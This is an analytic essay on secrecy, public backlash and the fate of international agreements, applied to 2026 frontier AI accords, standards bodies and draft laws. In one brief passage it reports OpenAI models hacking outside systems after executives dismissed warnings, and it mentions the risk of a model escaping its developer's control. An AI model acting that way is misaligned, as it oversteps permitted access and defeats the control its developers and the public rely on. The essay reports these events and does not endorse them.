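The Trans-Pacific Partnership fared much worse. Twelve countries, including the United States and Japan, negotiated it under confidentiality rules like those for ACTA. WikiLeaks published a draft of the intellectual property chapter in 2013, but the public saw the full official text only in November 2015, after negotiations ended. American unions and consumer groups attacked the secrecy, but they campaigned at least as hard on jobs, medicine prices and investor claims. Both main candidates in the 2016 presidential election opposed the agreement. Congress never voted on it, and Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017.

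Without the United States, the agreement could not take effect. Unless all twelve countries ratified it within two years, it needed ratification by countries with 85% of the group's combined economic output, and the United States alone accounted for well over half. The other eleven countries wrote a new agreement. It kept most of the text but suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and dropped the rule about economic output. It took effect in December 2018, and the United Kingdom joined six years later.

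The remaining parties to the two collapsed treaties could also have continued on their own, but too few of them wanted to. The Pacific countries continued without the United States because they still gained better access to Japan and to one another. An agreement can therefore survive the loss of a major party if the others still benefit enough from it.

### Open texts that people attacked anyway

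Negotiations on the UN's 2018 migration compact (the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration) were much more open. Governments spent most of 2017 consulting experts, cities, employers and migrants' organisations. The first draft went online in February 2018, and later drafts followed during six rounds of talks. The final text lists 23 objectives, is not legally binding, and states that each country keeps the right to decide its own migration policy.

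The United States had left the talks on the UN migration compact in December 2017, before there was a draft, and Hungary left as soon as the text was final in July 2018. The main campaign against the compact came that autumn, when far-right activists and parties in several European countries said it would create a right to migrate. Austria withdrew at the end of October, and others followed. In Belgium, the largest party left the government over the compact, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. The UN General Assembly still endorsed the compact in December, with 152 countries in favour, five against and 12 abstaining.

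German critics complained that their government had tried to slip the compact past the public. The drafts had been public for months, but hardly anyone had read them. Publishing a text on a UN website lets specialists object in time, but it does not inform the public. If national politicians have never talked about the text, opponents can still claim to have uncovered it.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) pandemic agreement faced a similar campaign over a longer period. Negotiations began in early 2022 and included public hearings and several published drafts, but governments did much of the detailed drafting in closed sessions. Opponents claimed that the agreement would let the WHO order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. The negotiators added a clause stating that it would not, but the claims continued.

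Talks on the WHO's pandemic agreement missed their May 2024 deadline, mainly because rich and poor countries disagreed about sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them. The United States left the talks in January 2025. The WHO's members adopted the agreement that May, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions, but postponed the hardest question to an annex that they had to settle before any country could sign. The agreement also needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so its opponents could still lobby national parliaments to reject it, an option the migration compact's opponents did not have.

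Both cases weigh against the idea that openness prevents a backlash. They don't show that openness was useless, since nobody knows how a secretly negotiated migration compact would have done. It could plausibly have done worse if a draft had leaked, whereas the actual draft went unread.

### Which difference matters most?

| Agreement | Openness | Effect on daily life | Approval step | Organised opponents | Result |
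|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment agreement | Drafts secret until a leak | Indirect, through claims against regulation | National ratification | Campaign groups, some unions | Abandoned in 1998 |
| ACTA | Drafts secret until 2010 | Direct, through internet use | European Parliament, national ratification | Mass protests | Rejected in 2012 |
| TTIP | Closed, then partly open | Direct, through food and product rules | European Parliament, Congress | Mass protests | Talks stopped by 2017 |
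| CETA | Closed | Similar to TTIP | European and national parliaments | Protests that spread from TTIP | Mostly in force since 2017 |
| EU–Japan | Mostly closed | Similar to TTIP | European Parliament | Very few | In force since 2019 |
| Basel accords | Closed, later with published drafts | Indirect, through bank lending | None for the accord, national rules afterwards | Banks | Lasted, with revisions |
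| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Closed | Little that people notice | None | Excluded governments | Lasted, with a long pause |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | Closed until the text was final | Wide, through jobs and medicine prices | National ratification | Unions, campaign groups | Continued without the United States |
| Migration compact | Drafts public | Little in the text, much in the campaign | UN endorsement, no ratification | Far-right parties and activists | Adopted, with several refusals |
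| Pandemic agreement | Drafts public, some closed sessions | Little in the text, much in the campaign | 60 ratifications | Opponents of lockdowns and of the WHO | Adopted in 2025 |

Secrecy alone is a poor predictor of which agreements collapsed. All three that collapsed began in closed talks, but so did five that lasted.

An agreement's content predicts opposition better than how openly it was negotiated. The Basel accords and the nuclear guidelines had few visible effects on ordinary people and drew no mass protests. But Japan saw less opposition than this pattern would suggest, and the migration compact drew more. Opposition seems to depend more on what opponents can persuade people to fear than on what the text would do, and those fears are difficult to judge in advance.

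A veto point does not explain the collapses on its own either, because parliaments approve most of the agreements they receive. The collapses best match a combination of organised public opposition and a veto point that the agreement has yet to pass. Six of the ten cases had both, and three of those six collapsed, while none of the other four did. Crespy and Parks reached much the same conclusion about ACTA.

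Most current AI agreements have no approval step, which would put them with the four that did not collapse. This is only mildly reassuring, because the migration compact still lost several countries and helped bring down a government, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group went 13 years without a plenary meeting. An AI accord has far fewer parties than the compact, so losing the same number would damage it more.

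Ten cases cannot prove much. If openness made no difference and three of the ten agreements were bound to collapse, both open ones would still survive 47% of the time (7/10 × 6/9), so their survival is very weak evidence for openness. All three collapses were among the six agreements that faced both opposition and a pending approval step. That pattern seems stronger, but it would still occur by chance one time in six. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because it assumes that somebody chose the grouping before looking at the results.

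The cases are also not independent. Campaigners against CETA borrowed their arguments from the campaign against TTIP, and ACTA's opponents had the example of the investment agreement. The ten cases are not a fair sample either. Basel and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are well known because they lasted, so including them repeats the original mistake in the other direction, by selecting for survival. The 14 EU trade talks avoid some of this bias, but they all involve the same negotiator and the same kind of agreement.

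The table lacks the most useful case for AI, which would be a binding agreement on a subject people care about, with the mandate and every consolidated draft public from the first day and a parliamentary vote at the end. TTIP doesn't qualify because its negotiators opened up too late and too little. The two UN texts either were not binding or had not yet gone through parliaments.

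## Survey experiments on secrecy and public support

A survey experiment can isolate the effect of secrecy, which a comparison of real agreements cannot. Everyone reads about the same agreement, but a computer randomly assigns each person an account of the negotiations. Every group therefore contains about the same mix of free traders, trade unionists and people who are barely paying attention. If one group likes the agreement less, the account it read is almost certainly the reason.

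### The German experiment on secret talks

Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, ran a survey experiment in July 2017 with 2,575 members of the German Internet Panel. The panel recruits its members in person and gives a computer and internet access to households that lack them, so it includes people online polls usually miss.

Respondents read about an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement that would probably benefit the German economy but that environmental organisations feared might increase air pollution. The other half read about an environmental agreement, also with one advantage and one drawback. Juhl and Hilpert avoided the words "free trade agreement" because German media had covered TTIP critically.

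Each half contained three groups of about 430 people. One group read nothing about the negotiations. Another read that the public had full access to information about each step and all proposals went online immediately. The last group read that the public had no access and the results went online only after the talks ended. Everyone then rated the agreement on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", and Juhl and Hilpert counted the top three answers as approval.

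| What respondents read about the talks | Approval of the trade agreement | Approval of the environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| Open | 56% | 76% |
| Secret | 36% | 57% |

These shares come from a statistical model, but the simple averages of the ratings lead to the same conclusion. Approval was about 20 percentage points lower for secret talks than for open ones, on both subjects. The margin of error is six or seven points, so chance differences between the groups clearly don't explain the effect.

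### What "16 percent less likely" means

Juhl and Hilpert report that an agreement is almost 16 percent less likely to win approval if negotiators made it in secret. This could mean a relative fall of 16% or a fall of 16 percentage points. If 60% of people would otherwise approve, the first would leave about 50% approving (60 × 0.84) and the second 44% (60 − 16).

The formula behind the number settles the question. For each respondent, Juhl and Hilpert used their model to estimate the probability of approval with secret talks and without them, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the results:

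average effect = average of [P(approval if secret) − P(approval if not secret)] = −15.89 percentage points

A difference between two probabilities is in percentage points, so the agreement with 60% support would fall to 44%.

But even this understates the gap between secret and open talks. "Not secret" covers both people who read about open talks and people who read nothing about openness or secrecy, and the calculation gives the comparison with the second group twice as much weight. Averaged over the two subjects, secrecy lowered approval by 14.1 points compared with saying nothing and by 19.7 points compared with openness. Weighting these by two thirds and one third gives 16.0, almost exactly the published figure. An agreement that would get 60% approval after open talks would therefore get about 40% after secret ones.

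The political importance of a 20-point loss depends on the initial level of support. The loss turned a majority for the trade agreement into a minority, but the environmental agreement kept a majority even after secret talks. A popular agreement can apparently survive some secrecy, provided that opponents do not organise.

### A penalty for secrecy or a reward for openness?

On trade, approval rose by 11.5 points when people read that the talks were open and fell by 8.6 points when they read that the talks were secret, so openness accounted for more than half of the gap in approval between open and secret talks. On the environment, openness did not raise approval, and the whole gap came from the drop in approval when talks were secret.

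Juhl and Hilpert think this is because three quarters of respondents already approved of the environmental agreement, which left little room for improvement. It may also reflect what people assume when they aren't told how talks were conducted. After the disputes over TTIP, many Germans probably assumed that trade talks were fairly secret, so openness surprised them. They may have expected environmental talks to be open and been surprised by secrecy instead. If that is right, the effect of secrecy on an AI agreement depends partly on what people already believe. People who assume that AI companies make private deals would not think much less of an agreement for being negotiated privately, but they might think more of one negotiated openly.

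The reward for openness also depends on people knowing about it. Juhl and Hilpert told everyone in the relevant groups about the openness, whereas the governments that negotiated the UN migration compact put their drafts on a website and hardly anybody noticed. Publishing documents without telling people about them would probably leave most of the public as uninformed as the experimental group that read nothing.

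### Why people marked the agreement down

Juhl and Hilpert suggest that people see secret talks as lacking a safeguard. If journalists and members of parliament cannot watch, nobody can warn about a bad clause before it enters the text. People who reason like this are guessing about terms they have not seen, and aren't necessarily offended by secrecy itself. They are much like the voters in the bargaining example who could not tell an honest negotiator from a dishonest one.

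The experiment cannot separate suspicion about the agreement's contents from dislike of the process itself. Juhl and Hilpert kept the agreement's stated consequences the same, but respondents knew almost nothing else about it, so they could imagine worse clauses in the secret version. The difference matters for anyone trying to restore support, because publishing the full text might reassure people who suspect bad clauses but would not satisfy those who resent having been shut out.

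Juhl and Hilpert found that secrecy bothers more than just the people who expect to lose from an agreement. Compared with reading nothing, reading about secrecy lowered ratings by 0.36 points on the six-point scale among respondents who said they benefited personally from globalisation, and by 0.44 points among other respondents. This helps explain how opponents of TTIP and ACTA could build such broad coalitions.

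Education seems to matter more than Juhl and Hilpert acknowledge. They describe the effect as uniform across groups, but it was −0.58 for people with a vocational qualification or a degree and −0.27 for people with neither, and the margins of error do not overlap. Some of this difference comes from the choice of comparison, since the gap measured against open talks was 0.65 points for the more educated and 0.45 for the less educated. Still, more educated people also tend to be more active in politics, so secrecy may reduce support for an agreement most among the people most likely to write to their member of parliament.

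Theory also predicts that secrecy does the most damage among people who already distrust the negotiators. Juhl and Hilpert did not group respondents by trust, so their study does not test this prediction.

Their experiment also tested only some forms of closed negotiation. It varied what the public could read and when, but not who took part or who had to approve the result. No group read about a compromise, such as publishing drafts but keeping conversations private, so the results do not show how much of the 20 points that would recover.

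### Secrecy as one argument among several

Outside an experiment, people usually hear about secrecy from campaigners, who also have other complaints. Dür (2018), in *How interest groups influence public opinion*, tested several of these complaints on the real TTIP negotiations. YouGov surveyed 6,826 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom in February and March 2015. A control group gave its opinion of TTIP on a seven-point scale. Twelve other groups each read one argument first, which the survey attributed to a named organisation such as Greenpeace, to business associations in general, or just to supporters or opponents.

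Dür calculated that, among French respondents, 40% of the control group supported TTIP. Support was 46% among those who read that it would create a specific number of jobs (150,000 in the British version) and 19% among those who read that foreign companies could sue their country in private tribunals for billions in compensation. The order was the same in all three countries.

The argument that the talks were held behind closed doors lowered approval only slightly, and Dür reports that the effect was the same whether the argument came from Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or unnamed opponents. Secrecy therefore seems to be a minor complaint compared with lawsuits by investors.

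But the comparison was unequal, because Dür wanted to test vague arguments against concrete ones and chose secrecy as the vague argument against TTIP. The vague argument in favour, that the agreement would benefit the economy, did no better, and if anything made people slightly less supportive. A more concrete complaint about secrecy might have worked better. ACTA's opponents, for example, could say that News Corporation had seen the draft internet chapter while the public had not. The argument about lawsuits also mentioned private tribunals, so some of its effect may have come from concern about secrecy.

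The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Dür compared people who read about closed negotiations with people who read nothing, and in Juhl and Hilpert's trade version the same comparison showed a loss of 8.6 points, not 20. Dür's respondents were also judging a real negotiation that critics had been attacking for more than a year, so some of them already knew about the secrecy. Dür presented the secrecy as an accusation, whereas Juhl and Hilpert presented it as a fact. The European Commission had published several of its proposals a few weeks earlier, which made the accusation easier to doubt.

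The concrete arguments had the most effect on people who knew little about TTIP. In the United Kingdom, where few people had followed the talks, support was 48% among those who read about jobs and 14% among those who read about lawsuits, a gap of 34 points. In Germany, where people felt much better informed, the gap was only 14 points. This suggests that the first concrete argument to reach a large audience has an advantage. Negotiators who stay silent until they have a final text may leave that advantage to their critics.

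### Who makes the argument

Dür found that the source of an argument hardly mattered, even to people who trusted the organisation concerned, but found one exception in a further experiment. In June 2016, Dür surveyed roughly 4,000 people in Germany and Spain on the Paris Agreement on climate change. Support dropped noticeably when they read that environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth opposed it, but not when large companies did. People seem to take notice when an organisation opposes something they would expect it to welcome. For an AI safety agreement, the equivalent would be public opposition from researchers who have spent years asking for one.

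Political parties have slightly more influence. Dür and Schlipphak (2020), in *Elite cueing and attitudes towards trade agreements*, surveyed 4,001 Germans and Spaniards and told most of them that a party supported or opposed TTIP. A control group read nothing about parties. Support from the party respondents would vote for raised their rating of the agreement by 0.26 on a seven-point scale, though this could be chance, and opposition from that party lowered it by 0.35. The effects were larger, at 0.43 and 0.49, when the stated position was not the party's real one, presumably because voters had already heard the real positions.

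Secrecy lowered support about as much as opposition from a person's own party did. In the German trade experiment, secrecy lowered the average rating by 0.31 on a six-point scale, compared with reading nothing. That is about 6% of the scale's range, and party opposition lowered support by a similar share in another study. The comparison is rough because the studies used different agreements and samples, but it makes it unlikely that the effect of secrecy is trivial.

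In Dür's 2015 survey, people who trusted business associations were more favourable to TTIP, and people who trusted Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth were less so. This correlation does not show that distrust of business caused opposition to the agreement. People who already disliked free trade may have come to distrust its advocates.

### Clauses that people reject

An agreement can be unpopular because of its contents rather than how it was negotiated. In *Treaty Design and Trade Attitudes*, Hahm, Osnabrügge and colleagues studied the contents of TTIP with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare two versions of an agreement that differ in several features at once. A computer sets each feature at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. In July 2015, 3,079 members of the German Internet Panel each made up to four such choices. The versions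 differed in how far they cut tariffs and harmonised product rules, which products they exempted, who endorsed them, and who would settle disputes.

Dispute settlement mattered most. Germans liked agreements that left disputes to domestic courts and strongly disliked those that sent them to private arbitrators. The published version of the study, *Who settles disputes?* (2019), reports that this held regardless of people's skills, knowledge of TTIP or national feeling. Abolishing half of all tariffs made an agreement only 3.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen than leaving tariffs unchanged. An endorsement from a German consumer organisation increased support, while one from the opposition parties reduced it.

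The study did not include secrecy among the features, so its effect cannot be compared with that of arbitration. The results do suggest that removing a hated clause can raise support more than opening up the talks, which fits what Catherine Lalumière and Jean-Pierre Landau told the French government about the investment agreement in 1998. The two remedies also overlap, because some of the hostility to private arbitration may be hostility to secrecy that would continue long after the negotiations ended. *Who settles disputes?* points out that the parties to an investment dispute can sometimes keep even the existence of the case confidential.

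### Explaining a decision, and getting results

Negotiators may be able to win public acceptance without letting people watch the talks. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues tested reactions to hypothetical school decisions. People accepted a decision more readily when the process was open, but decision-makers could also gain acceptance by meeting in private and then carefully explaining their reasons. For an AI accord, this would mean publishing why the parties chose each term and what they rejected. Schools are an easier case, however, because parents usually know who runs their children's school and can complain to them, while most people have no such access to an AI company or a foreign ministry.

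In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg reported a survey experiment in four countries that described organisations working on the economy, security and climate. Both how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed affected people's confidence in it. Good results might therefore lead people to forgive a closed process, but a new AI agreement has none to report yet. The finding also weakens the claim that good results alone would be enough.

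### Experiments on AI agreements

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI rules in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

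Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. But Brazilians slightly preferred companies to write the rules, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

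These results are fairly good news for the companies' planned standards body, which would have no government oversight. People would rather have a government in charge, but they seem to care much more about whether the rules aim at safety. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated each proposal separately. But in the experiment people could take a proposal's stated aim at face value. A real body run by AI companies would have to persuade people that it put safety first, and a closed process could make that harder because outsiders could not check whether it did.

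Neither trust in technology companies nor trust in government made a clear difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. Trust could still matter to an agreement. Someone who trusts the companies and someone who doesn't might both want rules but disagree about whether the companies should help write them.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, come closer to the question of who takes part in negotiations. They surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China in the summer of 2024. Respondents compared proposed international AI agreements that differed in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how strictly the rules would be enforced, and which risks they covered. The number of countries had the strongest effect, and people preferred broad participation. They also preferred the United Nations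 as leader over the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together, and they wanted at least some enforcement.

The smallest agreement that Gallego and colleagues tested had 40 participating countries, and people liked smaller agreements less. The Paris Declaration has only nine governments, far below the range tested. Its sponsors could invite others to join, but that may not satisfy people who want their country to help write the terms. Critics attacked the investment agreement because its sponsors planned to let developing countries join later.

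Support for international rules may also shrink when people learn what the rules involve. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a study of American opinion, found that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the mental work people do) drops sharply when respondents are told explicitly that the United States would give up some control. Many people also seem undecided. When Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to run the most capable AI systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". Undecided people may be easy to sway, as those who knew little about TTIP were.

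Neither of the conjoint experiments on AI varied whether negotiators worked in secret. The 20-point estimate therefore comes from studies of trade and environmental agreements, and either could be a poor guide to AI. Like an environmental agreement, an AI safety agreement promises to prevent harm, so people might start out in favour and expect it to be open. But an agreement written partly by the companies it is meant to restrain could raise the same suspicions as a trade deal. The German respondents were also judging an agreement with Australia, which probably few of them feared.

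### From a lower rating to a protest

Effects in survey experiments tend to be larger than effects in real life, as Dür acknowledges. Everyone in an experiment reads the sentence about secrecy, and nobody immediately reads a reply. Outside experiments, most people never hear how an agreement was negotiated. If 30% of the public learned that a trade agreement was secret, and each of them reacted as Juhl and Hilpert's respondents did, overall approval would fall by less than three points (0.3 × 8.6). The 30% is only an illustration, and a well-publicised leak could push that share far higher.

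The effects may also fade. Respondents in both Juhl and Hilpert's study and Dür's rated the agreement right after reading about it, so neither study shows what they thought a month later. But a campaign can keep repeating the complaint, which respondents read only once.

*Are citizens responsive to interest groups?* reports a field experiment in which a consumer group sent real campaign material to more than 5,000 people. The material changed what they said they intended to do as consumers, but not their attitudes. So a campaign against an AI company might lead some people to cancel their subscriptions without changing the public's average opinion of the company.

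Averages are also a poor guide to the small minority who protest. About 100,000 of Poland's roughly 38 million people marched against ACTA, or about one in 380. Each group in Juhl and Hilpert's experiment had about 430 members, so the same experiment in Poland would have included about one marcher per group. If secrecy doubled the number of people angry enough to march, an experiment of that size would not detect it.

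## Frontier AI agreements as they stand: who negotiated them and how they could fail

The real agreements on frontier AI are much thinner than the complete, clearly worded ones that people judge in survey experiments. Most have no legal force and took effect as soon as the participants signed. Of the main arrangements, only the European Union's code of practice is backed by fines, and it is also the only one whose drafts the public could read.

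| Arrangement | Who took part | What the public could read, and when | Approval by anyone else | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | President Trump and six companies | Final text, on the day of signing | None | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Press reports about the plan | None planned | Not yet decided |
| Joint statement of 22 September 2026 | 21 countries and the EU | Final statement | None | None |
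| EU code of practice | Independent experts and about 1,000 participants | Three drafts from November 2024, final text in July 2025 | European Commission and member states | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| US–China incident hotline | Two governments | White House summary, September 2026 | None | None |

The Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles resemble the first of these, since neither needed a parliament's approval.

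### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino lists its four layers of control:

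- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

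The chain ends with the company's own board. The accord carries no stated penalty, and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

Internal controls help only if managers act on the warnings they receive. Basu noted that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's staff had seen the danger, so more internal monitoring might have changed little. The accord's value therefore depends mainly on the auditors and the directors.

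The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei had called for slower development that month, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times. Trump had called the warnings hoaxes and, Austin writes, had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow down. In Putnam's terms, these win-sets overlapped little. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models.

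They also disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start, and the text allows for later laws. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the work as finished. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

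### A standards body without a regulator behind it

The planned Standards Authority started as a more ambitious idea. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. Altman and Amodei published plans around the same time. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing of models and a single body that could restrict access to dangerous ones. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

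The current plan is weaker. According to Stan, the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its founders have not said how it would enforce them.

Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. FINRA must also submit its rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for comment. By contrast, an AI company that the Standards Authority expelled could keep selling its models, and outsiders would have no guaranteed chance to object to the Authority's draft rules.

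The Standards Authority could still become powerful through the White House accord, because all six signatories need external auditors and it plans to certify auditors. If the other signatories accept its certificates, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will help decide who may audit their competitors Meta and xAI.

### Statements, a hotline and the Seoul commitments

On 22 September 2026, the EU and 21 national governments issued a joint statement asking for international supervision of the most capable AI systems, Stan reported. The next day, Altman promised the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. A call for oversight contains few commitments that anyone could break, so it is more likely to fail because governments turn to other issues.

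The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed the idea on 30 November. If the pact became a treaty, 34 of the 100 US senators could block the United States from joining. Trump could avoid that vote by joining through an executive agreement, as the United States did with ACTA, but a later president could leave just as easily.

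Talks between the United States and China have produced less. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But on 2 October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down broader cooperation.

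A hotline can last even when the two sides barely trust each other, because neither has to limit what it builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and kept it through decades of hostility. A hotline is also unlikely to draw protests.

Sixteen frontier AI companies, including one Chinese company, made an earlier set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. The frameworks were to define risks so severe that a company would not develop or release a model unless it could reduce them. Several signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The public hardly protested, either when the companies made the commitments or when some failed to keep them, so such pledges can evidently fail without a backlash.

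### The European code of practice

The EU's code was drafted much more openly than any of the others. Thirteen independent experts led the work from autumn 2024, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts before the final text. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, sets out how companies should assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

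Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, saying that it went beyond the law. But a company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act, the EU law behind the code, and show in some other way that it does so. From August 2026, the Commission can fine companies that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company therefore gains much less by leaving the code than it would by leaving the White House accord.

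The open drafts did not end complaints about access. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that AI developers had their own workshops with the experts. Most other participants had to submit questions through an online tool and hope their questions got enough votes. Anyone could compare successive drafts, but they couldn't tell from this whose arguments had led to a change.

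These complaints never grew into a mass protest. The Commission and the member states had to approve the code, but there was no parliamentary vote on it that campaigners could try to influence. The European Parliament had already voted for the AI Act, so the code has some input legitimacy, in Scharpf's sense, that the other AI agreements lack. The code's survival so far could be due to this legitimacy, but it could equally be due to how few people have heard of it.

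### Amodei's proposal for a law

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. The second essay followed on 30 November and outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
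- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.
- Government and industry would pace the development of frontier AI more generally.

Amodei's suggested speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model can help build the next one. The government could also block training or a release. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

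The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up research, which produces another better model sooner. During the wait, researchers would have to keep using the previous model. This slows them only by the difference in usefulness between the two models, so a 60-day wait delays research by much less than 60 days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but it suggests that the wait would not be enough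 without the other four elements.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. But a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so Amodei wants the rules to apply to everyone. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he writes.

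OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, published their own memo on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans, and would make companies prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. But Congress had passed no new law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Unlike the accord, Amodei's proposal could be voted down. Its supporters need a majority in a legislature that opponents can lobby, which makes it the American arrangement most like the two failed treaties. It was more open than the treaties, however, because Amodei published the outline before anyone had written a bill. Anthropic had been less open about an earlier text.

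### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the bill, the government therefore could not have blocked a model likely to cause $900 million in damage and no injuries.

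The draft would also have overridden some state laws. It relied on independent evaluators whom the AI companies could pay, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

The angriest critics were people who wanted AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, was now on the defensive. Within four days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc,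 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the resulting draft with "a small number of congressional offices". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and accepts that a company may circulate a bill that falls short of its ideal, but objects mainly that the terms were bad.

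This is the closest that frontier AI has come to the leaks that hurt the investment agreement and ACTA, but it ended differently. Anthropic could change its draft at once because nobody else had agreed to it, whereas the treaty negotiators would have had to reopen a bargain among many governments. The episode suggests that a leak does less damage while the sponsor can still change the terms. It is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy itself, because the critics would probably have attacked the same terms in a public draft, though earlier and without suspecting that Anthropic was saying one thing in public and another in Congress.

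### Capture, cartels and missing participants

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He argues that large AI companies could absorb fixed costs, such as audits, that would drive out some of their smaller competitors. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and half from one that earns $10 million.

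A size threshold would remove most of this problem, and the plans that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published in July were aimed only at the most powerful models. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and modify. Exempting those models would leave some of the danger in place, while covering them would give Sacks's objection some merit. The dispute about capture therefore depends largely on how dangerous small models are.

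Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in September that "the dispute is over who writes them" and who gets to take part.

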